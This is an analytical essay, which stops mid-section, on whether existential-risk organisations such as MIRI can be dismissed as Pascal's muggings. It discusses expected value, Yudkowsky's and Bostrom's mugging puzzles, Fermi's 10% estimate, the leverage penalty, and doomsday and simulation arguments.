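# Whether a research organisation's impact can be dismissed because its chance of averting catastrophe is tiny

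## The estimate in dispute and its parts

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. A few research organisations study such risks and ask donors for money, arguing that their work could help avert such a catastrophe. Critics reply that any one organisation's chance of making the difference is negligible, so the size of the catastrophe gives no reason to fund it. The two sides have argued mainly over the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of very capable artificial intelligence (AI), but the reasoning applies to any group that claims very large stakes, including one that watches for asteroids.

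A donor who hears both sides needs an estimate, and "negligible" is not one. Whether a chance is negligible depends on the stakes. A one-in-a-million chance of winning a hundred dollars is too small to bother with, but the same chance that a dam above a city will fail tomorrow is far too large to ignore.

### The terms

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The philosophers Hájek and Jackson illustrate this in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* with a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The bet's expected value is half of $10 minus half of $1, or $4.50, so a person who values every dollar equally should take it.

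The stakes of a catastrophe are how much better the world goes if it does not happen. Extinction would kill the people now alive, about 8 billion. If future people count too, the stakes also depend on how long and how widely humanity might live. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Alexander, 2015) discusses an estimate by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom of 10^52 lives (a 1 followed by 52 zeros) if people learn to travel between solar systems and to emulate brains in computers. Efficacy is the amount by which an organisation, or an extra donation to it, lowers the probability of the catastrophe. A grant that brings a risk down from 10% to 9.9999999% has an efficacy of one in a billion. Multiplying that by the stakes gives 8 lives if only people now alive count and 10^43 if future people count too, so it matters a great deal which count a speaker has in mind.

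Two more terms describe how evidence should change such estimates. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering a given piece of evidence. If one research programme in a hundred reaches its goal, the prior for the next is 1%. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 80% of programmes that eventually succeed solve a certain early problem, while only 4% of those that eventually fail solve it. Solving the problem then has a likelihood ratio of 20, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 20 to 99 and raises the probability from 1% to about 17%.

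### Efficacy as a product of four factors

Nobody can observe efficacy directly. It becomes easier to argue about as a product of four probabilities:

- the catastrophe is a real danger, in that it would happen if nobody worked to prevent it;
- people can solve the problem in time;
- this line of work bears on the solution;
- this organisation makes the difference, in that the catastrophe would happen without it and does not happen with it.

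Each probability is conditional on the events above it occurring. Otherwise, a sceptic can easily count the same doubt twice, first by lowering the probability that anyone solves the problem, and then by lowering the estimate of the work's relevance because the problem looks insoluble.

If the four factors are given invented values of 10%, 30%, 10% and 1%, their product is 3 in 100,000, or 240,000 present lives saved in expectation. A critic who thinks the true figure is vastly smaller must think at least one of the factors is vastly smaller, and can say which.

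Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, did roughly this when he assessed MIRI under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) gave a probability of over 90% that the institute's central distinction, between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals in an AI, would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. That estimate puts the chance that the work bears on the solution below one in ten, but leaves open how far below. His complaints about the staff's competence and the institute's few achievements concern whether this organisation makes the difference.

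Karnofsky also objected that the institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that any effect it did have would be to raise it. Multiplying the four probabilities cannot account for this because the result is never negative, so the estimate also has to subtract the chance of doing harm. Someone who believes the harm outweighs the help has enough reason not to donate, and that reason becomes stronger as the stakes increase.

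One person's chance of averting a catastrophe can be small even when the catastrophe is likely, but people have confused the two probabilities. On a conference panel in 2015, Bostrom called people's probability of making a difference to AI risk "low", and the journalist Dylan Matthews, among others, apparently took this to mean that Bostrom thought the danger itself speculative. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) reports Bostrom's explanation that he meant any given person in the audience was very unlikely to be the one who saves the world. He compared the work to volunteering in a presidential campaign.

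### Pascal's wager

The suspicion that large stakes are doing illegitimate work in these estimates usually goes by the name of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician. Pascal did not try to prove that God exists. He argued that believing is the best bet. In the modern reconstruction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out, belief brings an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has some finite value. Write p for the probability that God exists and f for the finite value of having believed in vain. The expected value of belief is then

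p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f = ∞

for any p above zero, while the expected value of not believing is finite. The evidence for God drops out of the calculation, since a p of one in a trillion serves as well as a p of one half.

The infinite reward also opens the argument to objections. A rival god might punish the same belief with an infinite loss. And as Hájek and Jackson point out, someone who resolves to believe only if they win a million-ticket lottery also has an infinite expected value, because a millionth of infinity is still infinity. The calculation therefore doesn't favour simply believing over entering the lottery. But they add that the wager doesn't need an infinite reward. Pascal's human audience is finite, so there is a lowest nonzero probability that any of them gives to God's existence, and a large enough finite reward will outweigh everything else even at that probability.

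### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, gave the finite version its name. In his *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Each added arrow makes the number vastly larger. 3^^3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each raised to the power of the one above it.

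Yudkowsky worried about a formal rule of reasoning that gives a hypothesis a lower prior the longer its shortest exact description is. A few symbols can describe 3^^^^3, so the number of lives in the threat can grow far faster than its probability shrinks. We can't count on an opposite possibility to cancel the threat, as rival gods might in Pascal's wager, because two tiny finite probabilities need not be exactly equal, and even the smallest difference between them, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would outweigh everything else. An AI built on such a rule might let the threat override every ordinary concern. Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, and he left the puzzle open.

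Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, recast the problem as a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet. The mugger first offers to return double its contents, then ten times, then 2,000 times. Pascal declines each offer, the last on the sensible ground that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less credible than a promise of 100. The mugger then claims magical powers, which he describes as "strictly finite", and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep *any* promise, however generous. Once Pascal has answered one in 10 quadrillion, the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 days for the loss of one, and Pascal, who has agreed to value all happy days equally, accepts.

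The order of the questions matters because Pascal had been lowering the probability as the promise grew, and he lost the argument once he agreed to a single probability for promises of every size. A later proposal, the leverage penalty, turns his first instinct into a rule by making the prior probability of being able to affect very many people shrink in proportion to their number.

### MIRI and the quarrel over its chances

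Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, MIRI spent several years mainly explaining the problem of AI safety to the public and to intellectuals, then took its present name and turned to technical research in 2013. Open Philanthropy became a major funder, giving over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI has since declared that its efforts failed to prevent an emergency, and it now calls for a halt to AI development until researchers know how to make smarter-than-human systems safe. The dispute over its chances dates from the earlier period, when MIRI was raising money for research.

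Critics' comparison with the mugger is understandable, because a charity of this kind asks for a modest sum and offers a small probability of an enormous benefit. Some supporters' arguments made the resemblance closer. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had argued that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. Matthews heard a similar argument at a conference in 2015, and the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints his account. The common reply to his doubts was that a very small likelihood of reducing AI risk still trumps global poverty, given 10^52 future people. A donor who accepts that reply has no need for evidence about the organisation, and paying the mugger is a mistake for the same reason.

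In the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. He reserved the word "mugging" for cases where he had no sense of the probability beyond its seeming very low, and where only the difficulty of thinking in sufficiently tiny numbers stopped him from dismissing it. He put the institute's success in that category, but granted that someone confident of a probability above 0.01% would reach a different conclusion. The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that one can often be sure a probability exceeds some low threshold without being able to state it exactly. He thought it plausible, though he could not show it, that a lifetime of effective donations would lower existential risk by one in a billion.

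Yudkowsky had already criticised the opposite error in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, published in March 2009. He described people who hear of a large payoff, notice the resemblance to Pascal's wager, and infer that the probability must be tiny without looking at the evidence for it. His example was cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. The two complaints are compatible, because a large payoff is not evidence that a probability is low and cannot replace evidence that it is high enough to act on. Anyone who accepts both complaints has to examine the support for each of the four factors.

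In August 2011 Karnofsky argued for Bayesian adjustment, which pulls a rough estimate of a charity's value back towards what is typical, and in May 2012 he published his long critique of the institute. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, answered in July with a *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. That summer Nick Szabo, in a post that circulated as *Beware Pascal's Scams*, objected that low probabilities in such arguments usually reflect poor evidence, unlike the known odds of a lottery. In 2013 *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* argued against Karnofsky's adjustment, and Yudkowsky's *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* rejected planning one's life around even a 1-in-10,000 chance, unless the true chance is higher than it looks. A reader of LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this took place, then raised the question in *How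 Does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*. In August 2015 Matthews revived the charge in Vox, arguing that nobody can tell a minute reduction in risk from one dozens of orders of magnitude smaller, and Alexander and MIRI both replied.

By then MIRI had rejected giving "just in case". It held that catastrophe from AI was highly probable if nobody acted, and said it would turn to other work if it thought otherwise. It quoted a 2013 passage in which Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of tiny probability. When a large effort either succeeds or fails, each added dollar raises the probability of success only slightly, which is ordinary. The reasoning becomes Pascalian when the whole route to a good outcome has a tiny probability and someone uses the payoff to end the discussion. This distinction answers the accusation of Pascal's mugging only if the route has a respectable probability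 of success, and declaring a medium chance is not evidence of one.

Three questions therefore need answers before anyone can dismiss or fund such an organisation based on these numbers. Do large stakes in themselves make it less likely that an organisation can affect them? Can efficacy be so low that it cancels out the stakes, and what would justify a figure that small? If researchers make progress on problems that once looked hopeless, how much should this evidence of tractability (how far added effort raises the chance of a solution) change the estimate for the field and for the particular organisation seeking money?

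## Whether large stakes make influence improbable

Yudkowsky's argument that large stakes do not make influence unlikely began with a lunch conversation. He had remarked that physicists might be wrong about the limits on how long a civilisation can last. If an infinite future is possible, he said, losing it would outweigh every finite mistake. His companion asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky's reply, in *The Pascal’s Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, comes down to four steps:

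1. Pascal's wager fails because the probability of its God is tiny, and because equally tiny probabilities of other gods attach the opposite payoff to the same act.
2. Neither fault comes from the size of the payoff.
3. A large payoff therefore does not show that an argument has either fault.
4. To find out whether it does, one has to look at the evidence for the possibility and at whether some opposite possibility of similar weight cancels it.

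Yudkowsky defended his own examples as the fourth step requires, without appealing to the payoff. He argued that many simple systems of physical law would let a computation run forever, so an infinite future does not depend on one oddly specific hypothesis, whereas the wager does. He also argued that cryonics should work if brains store memories as neuroscientists think, the storage company survives, and technology keeps advancing. He may be wrong on both counts.

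He also parodied the reasoning he was attacking: cryonics has a large payoff, so the argument for it holds even if the probability is tiny, so the probability is tiny, so there is no need to think about it. The third step, that the probability is tiny, does not follow. An argument that works at a tiny probability also works at a large one, so its robustness is no evidence of which probability is correct.

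The first step is the weakest. When LessWrong reran the post in 2013 as *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal’s Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, a commenter objected that the payoff really is the problem with the wager. The commenter argued that rival gods do not cancel exactly, because the existence of a religion is slight evidence for it, and that, as in Pascal's mugging, a slight difference is enough to decide the choice. This seems right about Pascal, but it does not affect the third and fourth steps. The size of a payoff determines how much a given probability matters, but the probability has to be established on other grounds.

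Yudkowsky later wrote, "PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS". A commenter replied that any finite version of the wager works only if the probability is high enough, so the error may be setting the probability too high. Someone who avoids the fallacy Yudkowsky describes can still make this error. The commenter's example of a "silly high" prior was 1 in 2,000.

### Fermi's ten per cent

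Yudkowsky's main historical example is a conversation among physicists in early 1939. Leo Szilard describes it first-hand in *The Intellectual Migration*. Szilard had just learned that a uranium nucleus splits when it absorbs a neutron. If the split released more neutrons, they could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might make a bomb possible. He wanted to keep this from the Germans, so he asked Isidor Rabi to speak to Enrico Fermi, who had been thinking along the same lines.

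Fermi responded "Nuts!", and Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission emitted neutrons and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor told him he had a 10% chance of dying from pneumonia.

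In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky argues that Fermi's 10% was too low, so he does not read the story as a success for multiplying a low probability by a high impact. Nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction, but he thinks it was the default projection from what physicists already knew, and in his view its impossibility would have implied some new physical fact. He suspects that Fermi was playing the solemn doubter and would have said 1%, or one in ten thousand, had he seen Rabi's reply coming. If people can lower a probability whenever someone points to the stakes, a rule of multiplying by the stakes will not help.

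Commenters objected that a low estimate was reasonable on the evidence of the time. No one had yet observed neutrons coming from fission, ordinary matter is stable, and the Earth had not exploded. Uranium-235 is also the only isotope that can sustain a chain reaction and occurs naturally in useful amounts, and without it a bomb in the 1940s would have been close to impossible. Yudkowsky conceded much of this within weeks. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013), he wrote that every route to nuclear weapons may have depended on uranium-235, in which case Fermi's estimate "may have actually been justifiable". He still could not see why it should be 10% and not 2% or 50%.

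The concession concerns the chance of a bomb, but Fermi's stated doubt was first about whether fission releases neutrons at all. Szilard had the better physical argument on that narrower question. In *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, Szilard and Zinn (1939) explained that the fragments of a split uranium nucleus have a large excess of neutrons and are probably in an excited state, so one might expect them to emit neutrons, perhaps more than one per fission. They published this after observing the neutrons, but Szilard recalled having the idea as soon as he heard of fission.

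Szilard's reminiscences also give reasons to be cautious about trusting such arguments. In December 1938, after years of looking for an element that could sustain a chain reaction, he had given up and written to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent application. A few months after the exchange with Fermi, the two of them and a colleague found that uranium in water emitted more neutrons than it absorbed, and believed that such a system would sustain a chain reaction. The physicist George Placzek later showed them that they were wrong about the water.

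Szilard settled the question of neutrons by experiment. He borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium, and saw the neutrons with Walter Zinn on the afternoon of 3 March 1939. Fermi had meanwhile set up a separate experiment, which also showed them once he borrowed Szilard's neutron source. So Fermi did not treat a 10% chance as a reason to stop looking. He and Szilard disagreed about whether to take precautions before the result came in.

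Yudkowsky returns to the example in the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* again asks what physical argument could have justified "Nuts!" It dismisses the point about the Earth not having exploded, because engineers can arrange atoms in ways nature does not, and it leaves out uranium-235. But its central claim, that "reality is not arranged so as to prevent events with large consequences", does not depend on what Fermi should have estimated. The enormous consequences of nuclear weapons did not alter the number of neutrons a uranium nucleus releases. Rabi used the stakes to decide how seriously to take Fermi's probability, without raising the probability itself.

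One case, though, is weak evidence of how often such warnings are right. People remember Szilard's warning because the bomb worked. A fair test would also count the momentous ideas that equally serious people pursued without success.

### A test for rules of reasoning

Yudkowsky drew a test from the case. He discards any rule of reasoning that would prevent someone from ever recognising a real danger and their chance to avert it. One rule that fails would have classed Szilard among "people who think the fate of the world depends on them", and no amount of evidence from physics could have changed that. Another multiplies the probabilities of a long list of things that must all go right, without counting the alternative ways each could go right.

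This second warning applies to any estimate of efficacy that multiplies several factors. For instance, the probability that people can solve a problem in time has to include every route to a solution. Estimating only the most obvious route makes that probability, and therefore the product, too small.

However, the test can reject an accurate rule because of the rare case in which that rule does badly. Suppose only one in ten thousand warnings of a certain kind is true, and no available evidence separates that one from the rest. A person who gives each warning a probability of one in ten thousand is reasoning correctly, but will still ignore the true one. A rule of taking every warning seriously would pass the test, but would leave no time or money for the real danger. Yudkowsky saw this problem, and advised against panicking over every 0.01% chance of something big because there would be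 dozens of them. His test works best against rules that no evidence could overcome, and gives no reason to reject a low starting probability that good evidence can raise.

Yudkowsky also refuses to accept the tiny probability and act anyway because the impact is so large. He doubts that anyone could work that way, since a Szilard who really believed chain reactions had only a tiny chance of mattering would have invented better refrigerators instead. He writes that he "abjure[s], refute[s], and disclaim[s]" multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts for existential risk. His practical reason is that several technologies, including AI and advanced biotechnology, could decide humanity's future in the coming century. If one project has only a tiny chance of affecting the outcome, another should have a larger chance of an equally large effect, and the money should go to that project.

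This argument depends on better alternatives existing. It also leaves open how small a probability counts as "tiny". In the comments, Yudkowsky said he was usually fine with dropping a one-time probability of 0.1% from his calculations. He thought 10% was much too high to drop from a major strategic decision, though he would be uncomfortable building his life around it.

A MIRI supporter who accepts the disavowal can no longer answer doubts about the institute's chances by pointing to the number of future lives. If a critic shows that the whole route from MIRI's research to a good outcome has a tiny probability, donors should, by Yudkowsky's own rule, give elsewhere.

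### High stakes together with a substantial probability

MIRI accepted those terms in its 2015 statement, which rejected giving "just in case". It said that a catastrophe was highly probable if nobody acted, but much less likely if safety work became one of the field's main concerns. It described such disasters as "neither unlikely nor unavoidable", and expected people who strongly disagreed about where AI was heading to work on something else.

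The statement makes two claims about probability, that the danger is real and that work can reduce it. Most of its support is for one premise of the first claim, that powerful AI will be built. Researchers were putting thousands of hours into making AI more capable, so MIRI expected them eventually to build systems that outperform people at any intellectual task, quite plausibly within the century. The statement gives less support for the claims that such AI would be disastrous without safety research and that MIRI's kind of research would help, and mostly reports that MIRI believed them.

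Yudkowsky's 2009 argument supports the claim that large stakes do not imply a low probability. This is easily confused with the claim MIRI needs, which is that the probability is not low.

Pascal's mugger could correctly use the 2009 argument to tell his victim that nobody can infer from the size of his promise alone that he is lying. But he would still have no evidence of magical powers, and so would have given his victim no reason to act. An engineer who reports cracks in a dam above a city can use the same argument, but the cracks are also evidence of danger and give people a reason to act.

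### Which claims reach a donor

The first proposition also needs a qualification. Large stakes do not imply a low probability, but the two can be correlated, and the correlation matters when there is little other evidence. Large asteroids are rarer than small ones, so before anyone has looked at the sky, a devastating impact is less likely than a minor one. Once astronomers have measured an asteroid's orbit, its size is no longer much evidence of whether it will hit.

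Donors are often in that position, because they hear claims before they can check them, and groups claim enormous impact more often than they can achieve it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 research groups could do a great deal to avert a catastrophe. Eight of the 10 say so, and so do 2% of the rest, or about 200 groups. A donor who hears the claim and knows nothing else should give it a probability of 8 in 208, or about 4%. Suppose also that 3,000 of the groups could do something more modest, such as raising a crop's yield slightly. With the same rates of true and false claims, 2,400 groups would claim this correctly and 140 wrongly, so the donor should give the modest claim a probability of about 94%.

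In this example, the larger claim is less credible because fewer groups could make it truthfully, even if people are as honest about large stakes as about small ones. The gap in credibility widens if large claims attract more money and attention, because people then have more reason to make false ones. If 10% of the groups that could not help said that they could, the probability would fall below 1%.

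This objection is better than the simple charge of Pascal's wager because it explains why a donor should be suspicious of claims about saving the world. It still does not justify calling the chance "negligible". A probability of 4%, or even 1%, is a starting point that evidence can change. Evidence about 25 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise a 4% probability to even odds. Szilard had a physical argument and could propose an experiment that took an afternoon. A donor who ignored both because most people who make such claims are mistaken would be making the error that Yudkowsky's test identifies.

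Some critics want a stronger discount, such as the leverage penalty or Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment. The observation that large claims are often false is not enough to justify either.

### Asserting a probability without evidence for it

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the second proposition in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), which discusses longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future should weigh heavily in what we do now. He argues that some of the claims behind longtermism are implausible to begin with and lack enough evidence to overcome that. One is the claim that AI poses a significant near-term risk that people can tractably reduce. The gambit is to leave both criticisms unanswered and reply that the claim must have some non-negligible probability, say 1%, and that this is enough when the stakes are so high.

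Thorstad's first objection is that anyone can argue this way. He invents the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would readily give this extremely bad future a probability below 10^−100. The sensible reply is to call the hypothesis implausible, rather than to name an equally wonderful future to balance it. Anyone who gives that reply is already arguing about probabilities on their merits.

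Thorstad adds that most of the specific claims one could make about the distant future must be very improbable, because they exclude one another. At most 100 incompatible hypotheses can each have a probability of 1%. The versions of longtermism he criticises often combine several strong claims: that existential risk is now perhaps 10 to 20% per century, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for a million years or more. He sees no reason to assume that the combination has a probability anywhere near 1%.

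This point is weaker against a broad claim than a detailed one. "Advanced AI will cause a catastrophe if nobody works to prevent it" covers many different futures, and its probability is the sum of theirs. The combination Thorstad describes matters mainly for estimates that count 10^52 future lives. A donor who counts only people alive today can ignore what happens to existential risk over the next million years.

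But such a donor can use the gambit fewer times. Each unsupported 1% divides the expected value by 100. If the estimate starts from 8 billion present lives, five uses leave less than one life in expectation, before accounting for how much difference the organisation makes. An estimate that starts from 10^52 lives stays large after many more uses, so people who rely on the largest numbers may feel little pressure to defend their probabilities.

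Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied in the comments that he had been misread. He said he was explaining how expected value works, and had offered the 1% only as an illustration for readers whose priors were close to his own. Thorstad had called one of the claims "inconclusive", and Chappell answered that an inconclusive or even improbable claim can still dominate an expected value. Chappell is right about that, and Thorstad is right that anyone who wants to use the 1% has to defend it. The two propositions about MIRI differ in the same way.

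The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely human extinction is within a decade, gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Its author would guess about 1%, and points out that this is an ordinary probability, close to the share of Americans who are in prison. People developing electric aircraft or malaria vaccines do not report anything similar about their own work, so the answers are more informative than a stranger's threat. But the author also notes that people who conclude that extinction is near tend to take jobs trying to prevent it. A survey of AI safety workers therefore overrepresents people whom the arguments convinced.

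Even if the 10% figure were reliable, it would address only the first of the four factors in an organisation's efficacy, whether the danger is real. A reader who works in AI safety made this objection in a comment on the essay, and Bostrom had made a similar one in 2015. If catastrophe is likely because the problem is too hard to solve in time, that could even be a reason to think MIRI is less likely to succeed.

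## The prior against being in a position to affect so many

The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason why large stakes might lower the probability. Commenting on Yudkowsky's original post about Pascal's mugging, he suggested that the fate of enormous numbers of people should have little to do with what any random person claims to be able to do. Yudkowsky developed this into the leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013).

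The argument rests on counting. Suppose at most 10 decisions can largely settle one person's fate, and at most 10 people share responsibility for each decision. Then at most 100 people are responsible for any one fate, and a population of P people contains at most 100 × P pairs of a responsible person and an affected one. Anyone responsible for X fates belongs to X of those pairs, so at most 100 × P / X people can be responsible for that many. A person chosen at random therefore has a chance of at most 100/X of being one of them. A different definition of responsibility would change the 100, but the maximum chance would still be inversely proportional to X.

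This prior is compatible with what Yudkowsky wrote about Szilard. Events with enormous consequences may be common, but only a few people can control each one. The argument also holds if everyone is honest, so it is separate from the suspicion that charities exaggerate.

### Why penalising complexity is not enough

The formal rule that had worried Yudkowsky in 2007 penalises complexity instead. A hypothesis that takes k bits to specify gets a prior of 2^−k, so one that takes 20 bits gets a prior of about one in a million. This penalty is enough to offset some muggers' offers. If a mugger offers to save a googol lives (10^100), a full description of his universe, his powers and his motives might well take more than 332 bits, which would put the prior below about 10^−100. But if he offers to save a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol), the description would have to be about a googol bits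 long to offset the offer, and a googolplex takes only a few words to define.

Peter de Blanc proved a general version of this in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). He constructed a sequence of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities can shrink, using a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers, which outgrow anything a computer program can calculate. Under priors of this kind, the expected value of an action converges to a definite figure only if there is an upper limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. (The proof covers utility functions that a computer can calculate.)

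The leverage penalty lowers a promise's probability exactly as fast as the stakes grow, so a promise to save X lives, with a probability of 1/X, is worth one life in expectation whatever X is. This penalty isn't enough on its own, because there are infinitely many possible promises, and one life for each adds up to infinity. Yudkowsky therefore keeps both penalties. A k-bit hypothesis about saving X lives then contributes 2^−k × (1/X) × X = 2^−k lives, and these contributions have a finite sum.

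Lowering a probability only because it leads to awkward decisions would be wishful thinking. Hanson's counting argument matters because it supports the penalty regardless of how anyone wants to respond to muggers.

### Finding 226 bits of evidence

Yudkowsky then applied the penalty to our own universe. The galaxies that people could one day reach contain something like 10^80 atoms, and he used the same figure, as a deliberately rough stand-in, for the centuries of life they could support. About 10^11 humans have ever lived, for a century or less each. If those humans decide what happens to everyone else, and up to 10 decisions of similar importance can settle any one fate, the prior probability of being among them is

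10 × 10^11 / 10^80 = 10^−68.

One bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2, so it takes about 226 bits to overcome a prior of 10^−68. That is less evidence than it seems, because anyone who flips a coin 226 times and writes down the results ends up rightly believing in a sequence that had about the same prior probability.

Yudkowsky thinks that looking around a room provides enough evidence to overcome this prior. If we take the universe at face value, only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries of life belong to people with organic bodies on an early Earth, and hardly anyone else has experiences like theirs. So those experiences are about 10^69 times as probable for an early human as for a randomly chosen inhabitant of the universe. Their rarity matters more than the amount of data they contain, though he mentions that the eyes send the brain about a megabit per second.

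Next he considers someone who might be one of 10,000 people who make major contributions to a project that saves the future. Narrowing all 10^80 centuries of life to the 10^11 early humans is a factor of 10^69, and narrowing those humans to the 10,000 is only another factor of 10^7. A critic who rejects MIRI's claim because nobody could be so special should find it far stranger to be alive on Earth this early.

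But a factor of ten million still matters to a donor, and here Yudkowsky's evidence is weak. He suggests that someone can be identified as one of the 10,000 by their experience of clicking the payment button on a charity's website. That experience can show that they are donating to a charity that works on existential risk, but not that the charity's project will succeed, which was part of the original description. Yudkowsky himself thought that applying these lessons to actual charities was probably a bad idea.

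The first and larger step also has a gap. People can learn by looking around a room that they are early humans and not later inhabitants of the same vast universe, but they can't learn that the vast future will exist. Nearly everyone who ever lives has such experiences if humanity dies out soon, but almost nobody does if it fills the galaxies. These experiences could therefore count as evidence, by a factor of about 10^69, that the future is short. This is the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie developed from lectures by the physicist Brandon Carter.

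*Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994) argues that finding ourselves early in history does not make a long history less likely, provided we first give a probability to each possible human history without assuming that we belong to it. Philosophers still disagree about whether this is the correct starting point. If the doomsday argument is right, and we begin with even odds between the two futures, the vast one contributes about 10^80 × 10^−69 = 10^11 centuries of life to the stakes. This is drastically less than 10^80, but still more than one century for each person now alive.

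### The Muggle

The post takes its title from a character who applies the penalty too rigidly. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the character refuses because the prior probability of being able to help so many is one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky. The character now believes that the mugger has extraordinary powers, but not that paying would save the lives. Believing that would take about a googol bits of evidence, more than any human brain can receive. A chance rearrangement of the character's neurons would always be a more probable explanation for whatever the mugger showed.

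A few days later, a colleague shows the character a set of simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, whose existence would depend on what we do now, so the character rejects the equations. This is worse than refusing to pay a mugger, because the character is using a rule about personal importance to reject a physical theory that fits the data.

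Yudkowsky found a partial solution. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times as likely if the mugger is telling the truth as if he is lying. The probability that paying will save X lives then rises from 1/X to a billion/X, which is still almost nothing when X is a googolplex. But multiplying it by X gives an expected billion lives saved, so the character should pay. This expected value depends on the strength of the evidence, so the mugger can't raise it by promising to save more lives.

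Yudkowsky found this "a bit suspicious", since the character hands over the money while remaining practically certain that it will do no good. He said he would question the prior instead. People with well-calibrated priors should almost never see strong evidence for something they had given a probability of 10^−100, so if they do, they probably assigned the wrong prior. But the mugger has to produce the evidence, not just ask his victim to imagine a hole in the sky. Yudkowsky had no formal rule for when to reconsider a prior, and he described the whole problem as wide open.

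### Deluded people and simulated people

A simpler explanation for most people's belief that they can help save the world is that they are wrong. Yudkowsky objects, as he did in Szilard's case, that if people accept this explanation, no evidence could change their minds, which makes them Muggles at odds of only a million to one. He adds that the same reasoning should lead them to conclude that they are deluded about living on Earth.

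That comparison is unconvincing, because we know of very few people who wrongly thought they lived on Earth, and a great many who wrongly thought they had a decisive part in history. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, uses a pack of cards to explain why this matters. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has a probability of about 1 in 10^68. We accept a random-looking order as real, but a perfect order has a plausible rival explanation, which is that nobody shuffled the pack. For someone who seems to be among the most influential people ever, the rival explanation is bad reasoning. MacAskill quotes Li Si, a philosopher of China's Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to unify the world at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

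In an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill supposes, as a rough estimate, that people in just one of the past 100 centuries would have had strong-seeming evidence that theirs was the most influential time. Evidence of that quality would then appear about 1% of the time when the claim is false, so its likelihood ratio is at most 100. He thinks even that ratio is generous, given the founding of the great religions, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars.

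Put like this, the objection does not trap anyone, because evidence that the mistaken people lacked can still raise the probability a great deal.

Another rival explanation is that we live in a simulation. Later civilisations might simulate their ancestors, and the simulated people would experience an early Earth just as the originals did. Yudkowsky considers a case with 10^20 simulated copies of an experience for every original. The chance of being an original would then be about 10^−20, which reduces 10^80 centuries of life to an expected 10^60. He concludes that our influence could still be large.

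However, the dilution may grow with the size of the future. If a civilisation uses a fixed share of its resources to simulate people like us, doubling its resources doubles the number of simulations, and the expected influence of a person with our experiences stays the same. Tomasik (2016) adds in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* that if most of our copies live in short-lived simulations, many copies help somebody nearby each time we do. This favours short-term help over attempts to shape the far future. But Harris points out in *Summary: Simulation expectation*, discussing work by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, that the argument for being in a simulation is only as strong as the belief that simulated people far outnumber the rest.

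### Whether the present is unusually influential

MacAskill measures a person's influence by the expected good they could do if they spent a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it. He asks whether altruists should spend now or save for a better opportunity. At a 5% return, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending it now makes sense only if today's opportunities are unusually good.

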